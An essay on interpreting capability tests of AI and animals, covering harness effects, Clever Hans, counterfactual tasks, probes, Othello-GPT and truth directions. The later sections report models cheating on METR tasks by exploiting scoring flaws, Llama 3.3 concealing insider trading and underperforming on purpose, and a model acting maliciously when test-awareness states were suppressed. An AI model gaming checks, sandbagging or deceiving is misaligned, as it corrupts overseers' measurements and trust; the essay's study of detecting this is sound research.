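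ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The two best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but there was also a large gap when the settings matched. The scores were 54.8 and 99.9 per cent at "high", and 35.2 and 96.7 per cent at "none".

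The adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives Astra back its own earlier work, so by the rule we can attribute most of the failures under the Standard harness to the loss of that work. Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports the same conclusion, that Astra can solve these games, because they treat such a program as one of the background conditions, and one good set of conditions is enough.

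ARC Prize still thinks that a future system with general intelligence should succeed with the Standard harness, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down. If that decision is part of the capacity being tested, the adapter removes part of the task as well as the obstacle, and 62.7 per cent is the relevant score. The score with the adapter is still good evidence of what the model can do when it doesn't have to make that decision.

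In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. Nobody supplied the answer, but the computer did much of the searching, and ARC Prize credits the result to the model and its tools together. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such arrangements to a notebook that someone reliably consults, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue can be part of her thinking. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and its tools as largely a matter of convention. They suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays the same in every test of it, and treating a sufficiently complex harness as creating a new model. On either view, a claim about what "Astra" can do is incomplete unless it specifies what "Astra" includes.

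Leaving this out can make comparisons misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol used the Standard harness, so the like-for-like figures are 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. Even these might be unfair to Sol as a measure of capacity, because the same conditions can hold one model back more than another. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions that suit it best, which would also require Sol's score with the adapter.

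## What a passed test shows

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to have learned arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping his hoof, and his owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to read, count and add. Hans also answered questions from other people, so a trick by von Osten seemed unlikely.

### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, someone held up a number that only Hans could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. They then repeated each sum with the total known.

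| What Hans had to do | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Find a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Von Osten could have blamed the failures on tiredness or the strange procedure. Pfungst had guarded against this by alternating questions whose answers the questioner knew with ones he didn't know the answers to, so a tired horse should have failed at both. He also watched for other people who might be helping. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper was present and happened to know those four answers.

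Hans always strained to see the questioner, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. With the blinders on, Hans got 89 per cent of answers right when he could still see the questioner and 6 per cent when he couldn't, so the discomfort of wearing them did not explain his failures. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without realising it, and he stopped.

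Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. The earlier failures had shown that Hans needed help, and this experiment showed that the help came from the questioner's movements. Hans's successes were still evidence of a capacity to detect movements that people standing nearby never noticed.

### Morgan's canon

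In the 1890s, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it adequately. Reacting to a movement is lower on Morgan's scale than doing a sum, so this rule, known as Morgan's canon, counts against von Osten's conclusion and in favour of the head movements.

Critics object that the canon is biased towards lower explanations. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the evidence is no reason to prefer the lower one, and a scientist who always prefers it will deny some animals capacities they have. She could instead suspend judgement until an experiment distinguishes between them. Applying the canon leads to the right conclusion about Hans, but it would have led to the same conclusion about a horse that really could add, if that horse had only ever faced questioners who knew the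 total.

### Do apes know what others can see?

Researchers who study whether apes understand other minds have faced this problem for decades. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the standard test for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, although the child knows the marble is in the box.

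Apes can't answer in words, so experimenters track where they look. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016) reports that apes of three species looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be. But the apes could have done this without any idea of belief, by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested an even simpler explanation, that general effects on attention had guided the apes' gaze. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) ran a version with inanimate objects, as she had recommended, and found no evidence for her explanation. That control did not rule out the possibility that the apes were following the rule about searching.

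Such rules are hard to exclude because anyone who can see something usually also gives visible signs of seeing it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives the example of a rule that a person will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it. To rule them out, Heyes proposed in 1998 letting an animal look through unfamiliar goggles, then testing whether it knows what somebody else can see through them.

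In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues applied this idea with a barrier instead of goggles (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*). They divided 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans into two groups. Each ape spent about five minutes in front of a barrier covered in white cloth while an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it. One group could see through the cloth from close up, while the other group's cloth was opaque. From a distance the two barriers looked identical.

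On a later day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. In it, an ape-like character called Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while an actor watches. The actor goes behind the barrier, and Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The actor returns and spends six seconds reaching towards a point between the boxes.

An ape that applies its own experience of the barrier to the actor should expect him to search the original box if the barrier is opaque, because he missed what Kong did. If the barrier is see-through, the ape has no reason to expect him to search either box, because he knows that both are empty. The rule about searching, applied to what the apes could observe, predicts no difference between the groups, because the actor did the same things behind what looked like the same barrier and the apes had never watched anyone else use one.

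Kano and colleagues gave each ape this score:

(time looking at the original box − time looking at the other box) / (total time looking at both)

An ape that looked at the original box for three seconds and at the other for one second would score 0.5, and an ape with no preference would score 0. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box. The 13 that had experienced the opaque barrier favoured the original box, while the 17 that had experienced the see-through one showed no clear preference. If the kind of barrier made no difference, a gap between the groups at least this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

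This is modest evidence, since more than a third of the apes produced no data and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues accept that the apes might have learned that the opaque barrier blocks a straight line between a person and an object, then applied a rule about how people behave when something blocks that line. But this rule is more complicated than the original one, and it still requires the apes to apply what they learned from their own experience to someone else.

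Even if the apes worked out what the actor could see, they may only have tracked where he last encountered the object, without attributing a belief to him. Kano and colleagues suggest testing this with someone who is wrong about what an object is, rather than where it is, because apes could not predict that person's actions by simple tracking alone.

Results with other species and tasks are mixed. Chimpanzees in earlier studies did not beg more from a person in a see-through mask than from one in an opaque mask, but they did use what they had learned about a screen when competing for food. Dogs did not use their own experience of barriers. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* argues that working out what others know in order to communicate with them can be central to human interactions, but not to those of great apes.

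### Arithmetic in unfamiliar bases

Language models have a shortcut the apes lacked, because their training text may contain a familiar test and its answers. In "Reasoning or Reciting?" (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this by changing an assumption in each of 11 kinds of task while keeping the method much the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in unfamiliar bases. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89.

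GPT-4 was almost perfect at addition in base nine's familiar counterpart, base ten, but much worse in base nine. To check whether it understood the notation, Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base nine (the answer is 20). GPT-4 generally did well on these, so misunderstanding the notation is unlikely to explain the gap. It also added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Practice with particular bases explains this pattern better than a general ability to add in any base. Still, GPT-4 got some of the sums in unusual bases right, so it was not only repeating memorised answers.

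Wrong answers can also separate the hypotheses. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints models' answers to 66 + 50 in base seven. Some gave 116, the base-ten answer, which a random slip would be unlikely to produce. Others correctly gave 146. In one correct answer, the model converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, added them to get 83, and converted the total back to base seven. This method is valid, but it relies on base-ten addition. A correct answer in an unfamiliar base therefore does not necessarily show that a model can carry in that base.

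A single attempt at each problem cannot show whether a model that fails is unable to solve it or made a slip. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares arithmetic in bases seven and ten by giving each model 32 attempts at every problem and recording the share of problems it never solves. A model that gets a problem right one time in ten has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so failing every attempt is stronger evidence of inability than a low score.

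Another kind of change keeps the arithmetic the same but alters the answer options. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tests a model called Jev on multiple-choice questions, then removes the correct option so that Jev should reject all the others. On problems that involve rounding up, such as rounding 96 ÷ 14 up to 7, Jev picked the right answer in 18 of 20 cases, but when that answer was removed it rejected the remaining options in only 2 of 20. On problems that involve comparing fractions, it picked the right answer in all 20 cases and rejected the wrong ones in 19 of 20.

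The rounding result suggests that Jev often picked the most plausible option without relying on an exact calculation. But Jev showed a similar gap in calculations about time, and there it rejected most wrong answers when asked only whether a proposed answer was true. It could apparently check an answer but often didn't when choosing among several. Its good marks on the original test were better evidence that it could recognise the right answer than that it would notice when the right answer was missing.

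### When a changed task is informative

Suppose we are deciding between two hypotheses, that a model has a capacity and that it uses a shortcut. By Bayes's theorem, a result multiplies the odds in favour of the capacity by

P(result if the model has the capacity) / P(result if it uses the shortcut)

Hans's public performances had a likelihood ratio of about 1, since a horse that could add and a horse that watched the questioner's head would both have passed. Suppose instead that a model with the capacity would pass a changed task nine times in ten, and a model with the shortcut one time in ten. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has the capacity by 9, and a failure divides them by 9.

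If changing the task also adds an unrelated difficulty, even a model with the capacity might pass only three times in ten, compared with one in ten for a model without it. A pass would still triple the odds that the model has the capacity, but a failure would lower them only slightly, multiplying them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Failing a task that is harder than it needs to be is therefore weak evidence against a capacity, though passing it can still be good evidence for one.

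When a test is repeated with altered problems, the meaning of the result depends on what was altered. "GSM-Symbolic" (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, though the best models' scores fell very little. A model that relies on memorised answers will get problems with new numbers wrong, but if the new numbers are larger, the sums are also harder, so a small fall is difficult to interpret.

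Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more, by up to 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, as we would expect from a system that turns every number in a problem into an operation. A defender of the models could reply that school problems seldom contain useless facts, so it was reasonable to treat size as relevant. An examiner could test this by adding a warning to the problems that some facts may be irrelevant, without indicating which.

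Sometimes the added difficulty comes from requiring a separate capacity. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares problems in which a model only has to follow the effects of a changed quantity with problems in which it must also infer a hidden one. For example, a shop sells eight apples and has 15 left, and the question is how many it would have left if it had sold five. The solver must first work out that the shop started with 23 apples, then subtract five to get 18. GPT-4o scored 93.1 per cent on mathematics problems without a hidden quantity and 68.6 per cent on those with one. Addition in base nine doesn't require this kind of inference because the prompt states the base, so GPT-4's failures on it are not evidence about the ability to infer hidden quantities.

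### Altered false-belief stories

The transparent popcorn bag was one of several changes Ullman made to well-known false-belief tests in "Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks" (2023). In other versions, the person filled the container herself or can't read its label. A model that recognises the plot and gives the usual answer should get these stories wrong, as GPT-3.5 often did, while one that works out what the person knows should get them right.

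Newer models may have been trained on Ullman's stories, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new ones written on the same principles. Models received 1 point for a correct answer with correct reasoning and half a point for coming close. All the models passed the standard test, and most did well on most of the altered stories. Nearly all of them failed four stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away but leaves it in plain view. The table gives average scores calculated from the paper's results.

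| Model | Ten other altered stories | Four stories with a moved object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 |

In one of the four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu comes home he can see the flower, so he has no reason to look on the chest. Claude predicted that he would look on the chest, and described the story as a "classic false belief task" in the summary of its reasoning.

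De Haan and colleagues doubt that the models were just matching a familiar plot. They argue that one has to picture the scene to notice why the alteration matters. But the models did much better with see-through containers that had misleading labels, where they also had to notice what someone could see, so the familiar plot about a moved object may have contributed to the failures. A check like the one for base nine would help decide between these explanations. If Claude can say what a person entering the room would see, but still predicts that Adu will look on the chest, its error has some cause other than an inability to work out the scene.

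Games avoid familiar plots. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from people, while GPT-4.1 earned 18.5. When the experimenters made GPT-4.1 predict the employer's choice before each move, its average rose to 27.8.

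Sohail and colleagues also used a version of rock-paper-scissors disguised by replacing the names of the moves with meaningless letters. GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than the human players. This is good evidence that it can anticipate an adaptive opponent. It doesn't settle whether GPT-5 attributes beliefs to the opponent, because a player could also win by learning how the opponent's choices depend on the player's. As with the apes, separating these explanations would require a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

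### Good directions from an impossible map

Some shortcuts work so well that ordinary tests rarely expose them. In "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and reached the destination, which suggested that they had learned the street map.

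Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing how the networks continued different routes. Two routes to the same junction should leave the same onward journeys open, because it no longer matters how the driver got there, and routes to different junctions should leave different journeys open. The networks often violated both requirements. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets.

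The faults mattered once a journey departed from the planned route. Forcing a detour at about 1 per cent of turns reduced one network's share of valid routes from nearly all to about two-thirds. This is a fair test, because a driver with an accurate map can plan a new route from wherever she is. A network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random journeys handled detours much better than one trained on shortest routes. Shortest routes avoid most wrong turnings, so they contain few examples of recovering from one.

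Vafa and other colleagues asked a similar question about physics in "What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025). They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

so doubling the distance r reduces the force to a quarter. A network that had derived the orbits from this law should find it easy to learn to predict the forces. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs further on examples of forces, then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formulas they found looked nothing like Newton's, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

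This result is strong evidence that the network had not found Newton's law, but it does not show that the network had merely memorised orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton, using rules about ellipses that don't mention force. The network may likewise have learned regularities that predict orbits but not forces.

### What counts as passing

An examiner has to decide what counts as a success before treating one as evidence. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, summarises its results as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

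How an examiner scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails two, and cheats on the other four, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the examiner discards those runs. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two scoring rules.

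How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model can do the work, cheating should not count as success. But counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Harding and Sharadin's account suggests discarding these runs, since the model's output was not directed at the task. But if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, discarding them makes it look more capable than it is. Examiners can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the flaw that allowed the cheating and running the same tasks again.

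### What robust success leaves open

Even genuine success on well-chosen tasks can depend on several abilities. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a four-button game. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tries buttons for up to 15 rounds, then says which one is different. If the first press shows red, the probability that the pressed button is the different one rises from 25 per cent to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5 per cent.

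People chose correctly in about 61 per cent of games, and the best models did about as well, compared with 67.8 per cent for the best possible strategy. Guiomar and colleagues located the shortfall by keeping each player's button presses but replacing the final choice with the best one given that evidence. Any remaining gap from the best strategy came from the player's choice of buttons to press. This revealed differences that could not be seen in the total scores. Several reasoning models drew conclusions from the evidence as well as people or better, but every model was worse than people at gathering it.

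A system can also use knowledge perfectly without being able to acquire more of it. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Yiling Wu (2026) imagines two systems that have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can answer every question about which places connect and which route is shortest, including new ones. Each then receives reports about a different set of passages between the six places, covering all 15 possible connections. Only one system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one.

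No test on the original map could have revealed this difference, however many routes it included. Passing such a test is good evidence that a system can navigate with a map it already has. To learn whether it can make a map, an examiner has to give it reports about a new place and then ask for directions there.

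## Whether a network uses the information found inside it

Vafa and colleagues inferred the taxi networks' map from the directions the networks gave. Researchers can also look for a map, or any other information, in a network's activations, usually with a probe. To find out whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs, for example, they run the model on thousands of sentences and record its activations at one layer for every word. They then train the probe to match these activations with the correct labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each label a score

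score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and picks the label with the highest score. The x's are the activations, and each label has its own w's and b. Training changes only these numbers and leaves the model as it was. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new sentences.

If the probe does well, the activations contain enough information to tell nouns from verbs. The model may still not use that information, just as the table device did not use its lamp. The probe may also have worked out much of the distinction itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) notes that a theorem of information theory implies that a model's internal states can't carry more information about anything than its input did. Whatever a probe finds in the activations was therefore already in the sentence, where a good enough reader could have found it.

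### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 grammatical labels. For their control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a label at random, so that "love" might always count as an adverb and "Paris" as a preposition. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

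The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's success is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have learned almost any labelling. Reducing the extra layer to ten units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy on the real task.

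*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises each word's label. We can still use selectivity to compare two probes, but a selectivity of 26 has no fixed meaning, because a different arbitrary task would give a different number.

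A control is more useful if it reproduces a shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's step-by-step working, will help the model recover the right answer. Early states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes therefore learn from labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

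Garg compares each score with two others. The floor is how well one could predict the same thing from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well one could predict it from the whole input. The probe's share of the range between them is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, networks had to combine the results of several studies, and a probe explained 64 per cent of the variation in how much weight the studies deserved together. The floor was 1 per cent and the ceiling 82, so the probe covered 63/81 of the range between them, or 78 per cent. With noisier studies the probe explained only 40 per cent, but the floor was 9 and the ceiling 47, so it covered 31/38 of the range, or 82 per cent. The probe explained less because the data were less informative, while the network still captured about as much of the available information.

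These comparisons help us decide how much of a probe's success to credit to the activations. To find out whether the network uses the information, we have to change it and see what happens.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

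Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as F5 and D6. The data did not include the rules, the board or any indication of which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

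The network could not have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on test games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than about 27 per cent on an untrained one. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network and 26.2 per cent on the untrained one, so training had evidently made the board much easier to recover.

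The probe's success doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training, recover the list of moves from the activations, and use both to work out the board. The comparison with the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because the trained network might just keep a clearer record of the moves.

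To test whether the network used the board information, Li and colleagues chose one disc, calculated how each activation affected the probe's output for that disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the output changed from white to black. A change at one layer did not always last, because the next layer could restore the disc's original colour from information they had not edited. They therefore repeated the change at five successive layers.

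If the network uses the board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board. The experimenters took as many of the network's most likely moves as there were legal moves on that board, so if the board allowed eight moves, they took the top eight. They counted an error for each illegal move among these and for each legal move missing from them. The table gives the average number of errors.

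| Altered boards | Without the intervention | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play could produce | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that legal play could never produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards are the stronger test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the intervention cannot have worked by replacing the record of one game with that of another. The results are also too specific to come from damage to the network, which nearly always switched to the moves that the altered disc made legal.

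### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). A black disc therefore counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed set of weights can pick out black on both. When they trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

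A probe's failure to find some information in a network is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude more generally that a model's variables may not be the ones we expect.

The new probes are also much less likely to have computed the board themselves, because the board depends on the moves in a way too complicated for a linear probe to calculate from a simple list of them.

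Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to intervene. If x is the list of activations at a layer and p is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", the new activations are

x′ = x + αp

where α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

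Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the board first and then the legal moves. But from about halfway through a game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the whole board could. Most squares are full by then, so simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet when they altered the network's internal representation of the board late in the game, its predictions still followed the altered board, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to use the board even when it has another way to find legal moves.

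### Later tests of the board

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, on Othello. The models learned very similar features of the board, so the original result was not limited to one small network. But it depends on the games in the training data. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and even their best probes of that network misclassified 9.4 per cent of board squares.

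Vafa and colleagues later tested such a network in the same way as the taxi networks. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that it did not treat the same board as the same state, since it might predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. When the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this fault, perhaps because random play reaches a much greater variety of positions than expert play.

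Cao and colleagues studied the rules of the game by training probes on the activations of the network trained on random games. The probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn. Another detector needed no labelled examples, because it measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it picked out the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues have not yet tried to make the network break a rule by changing these activations. The evidence that the network uses a representation of legality is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it uses one of the board.

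### The search for a direction of truth

Finding information about truth inside a language model would be more useful than finding a board position, because it might show when the model is mistaken or lying. If the model's activations for true sentences lie mostly on one side of a boundary and those for false sentences mostly on the other, the direction from the false side to the true side may be how the model represents truth.

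In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false about topics such as cities and animals, then tested them on a topic they had left out. The probes were right 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Probes of this kind failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried them on sentences containing "not". "Paris is not in Italy" is as true as "Paris is in France", so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

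Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022). They gave the probe pairs of opposite statements and trained it to minimise

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are its readings for the two statements. The first term requires the readings to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Readings of 0.95 and 0.05 score 0.0025, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. But many properties other than truth also switch between opposite statements. In "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to film reviews, and the probe often picked up what Alice thought instead of whether the review was favourable.

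"Truth is Universal" (2024), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, explains the failure on negated sentences. They found two relevant directions in the activations. One separates true from false in all sentences, while the other does so with its sign reversed when a sentence contains "not". Suppose "Paris is in France" measures +1 on both, and "Paris is in Italy" measures −1 on both. Both directions separate these sentences equally well, so a probe trained only on such sentences may add them together, giving +2 and −2. "Paris is not in Italy" measures +1 on the first direction and −1 on the second, so the same probe gives it 0 and cannot classify it. Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions by training on sentences with and without "not", and they classified about 94 per cent of statements correctly.

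"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" (2025) examines deception, which is related to falsehood but not the same. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then applied them to situations in which Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still thought this too unreliable to be a robust defence. A probe could also succeed by detecting that a model is playing a dishonest role, without reading what the model represents as true.

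Some evidence suggests that models use truth directions. In "The Geometry of Truth" (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models to label statements as true or false. Adding a truth direction to the activations for a false statement made the model more likely to label it true. This shows that the direction affects the label, but a belief should also affect advice and plans. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that no state in a language model may meet their requirements, and think it would then not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs. Later probes have dealt with the problem of negation, but researchers still have to show that a truth direction guides a model's behaviour when nobody has asked it whether a statement is true.

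### A state that serves many purposes

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported evidence of such general use in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model might produce then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The average picks out states that tend to make the model produce a word across contexts rather than in one particular context.

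The Jacobian lens turns the activations at any point in a network into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. Unlike a probe, the lens does not need labelled examples of what it is meant to find.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened by exchanging the strengths of two words. Suppose the activations are

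a × (direction for "France") + b × (direction for "Japan") + everything else

The intervention swaps a and b and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model relies on this state, it should now answer Tokyo when asked for the country's capital, yen for its currency and Asia for its continent. Anthropic reports that the model can use a single "France" state to recall the capital, the currency or the continent.

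The researchers also blocked all states of this kind. The model still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The swaps are better evidence than the blocking, because almost any damage to a network is likely to affect difficult tasks first.

These states are more like thoughts than the states behind a speaker's grammar, which only help her understand sentences. The method selects states by their effect on what the model says, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. The model also uses them in reasoning it does not put into words, which is a discovery because the method does not guarantee it.

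The lens produces a list of words, which doesn't show how they combine into a thought. "Kill" and "humans" might appear in the list for either of Chalmers's examples, "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The list also leaves out the model's attitude. In some safety tests, the lists included words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing those states sometimes led the model to behave maliciously. The states evidently affected its behaviour, but "fake" could stand for a firm conclusion that the situation was a test, a suspicion, or just a possibility the model was considering. The basic version of the lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

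The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found several of the functions the theory describes, but not its full architecture, which in the brain includes loops that send signals back to earlier stages. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory and wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and some of the later findings address their questions. The results support attributing to the model some states that function as thoughts do. This is a weaker claim than saying the model thinks as people do, and it is separate from the question of whether the model is conscious.

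### Using a representation and acquiring one

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng took Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. The strength of this claim depends on what "world model" means. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers in this field increasingly use the term for any internal representation from which the state of the world could be reconstructed. Decoding the board with a probe is enough to support the claim that a network has a world model in this sense. Intervention experiments can also show that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. Tests on new games, and on different move sequences that lead to the same position, show how widely it can do so.

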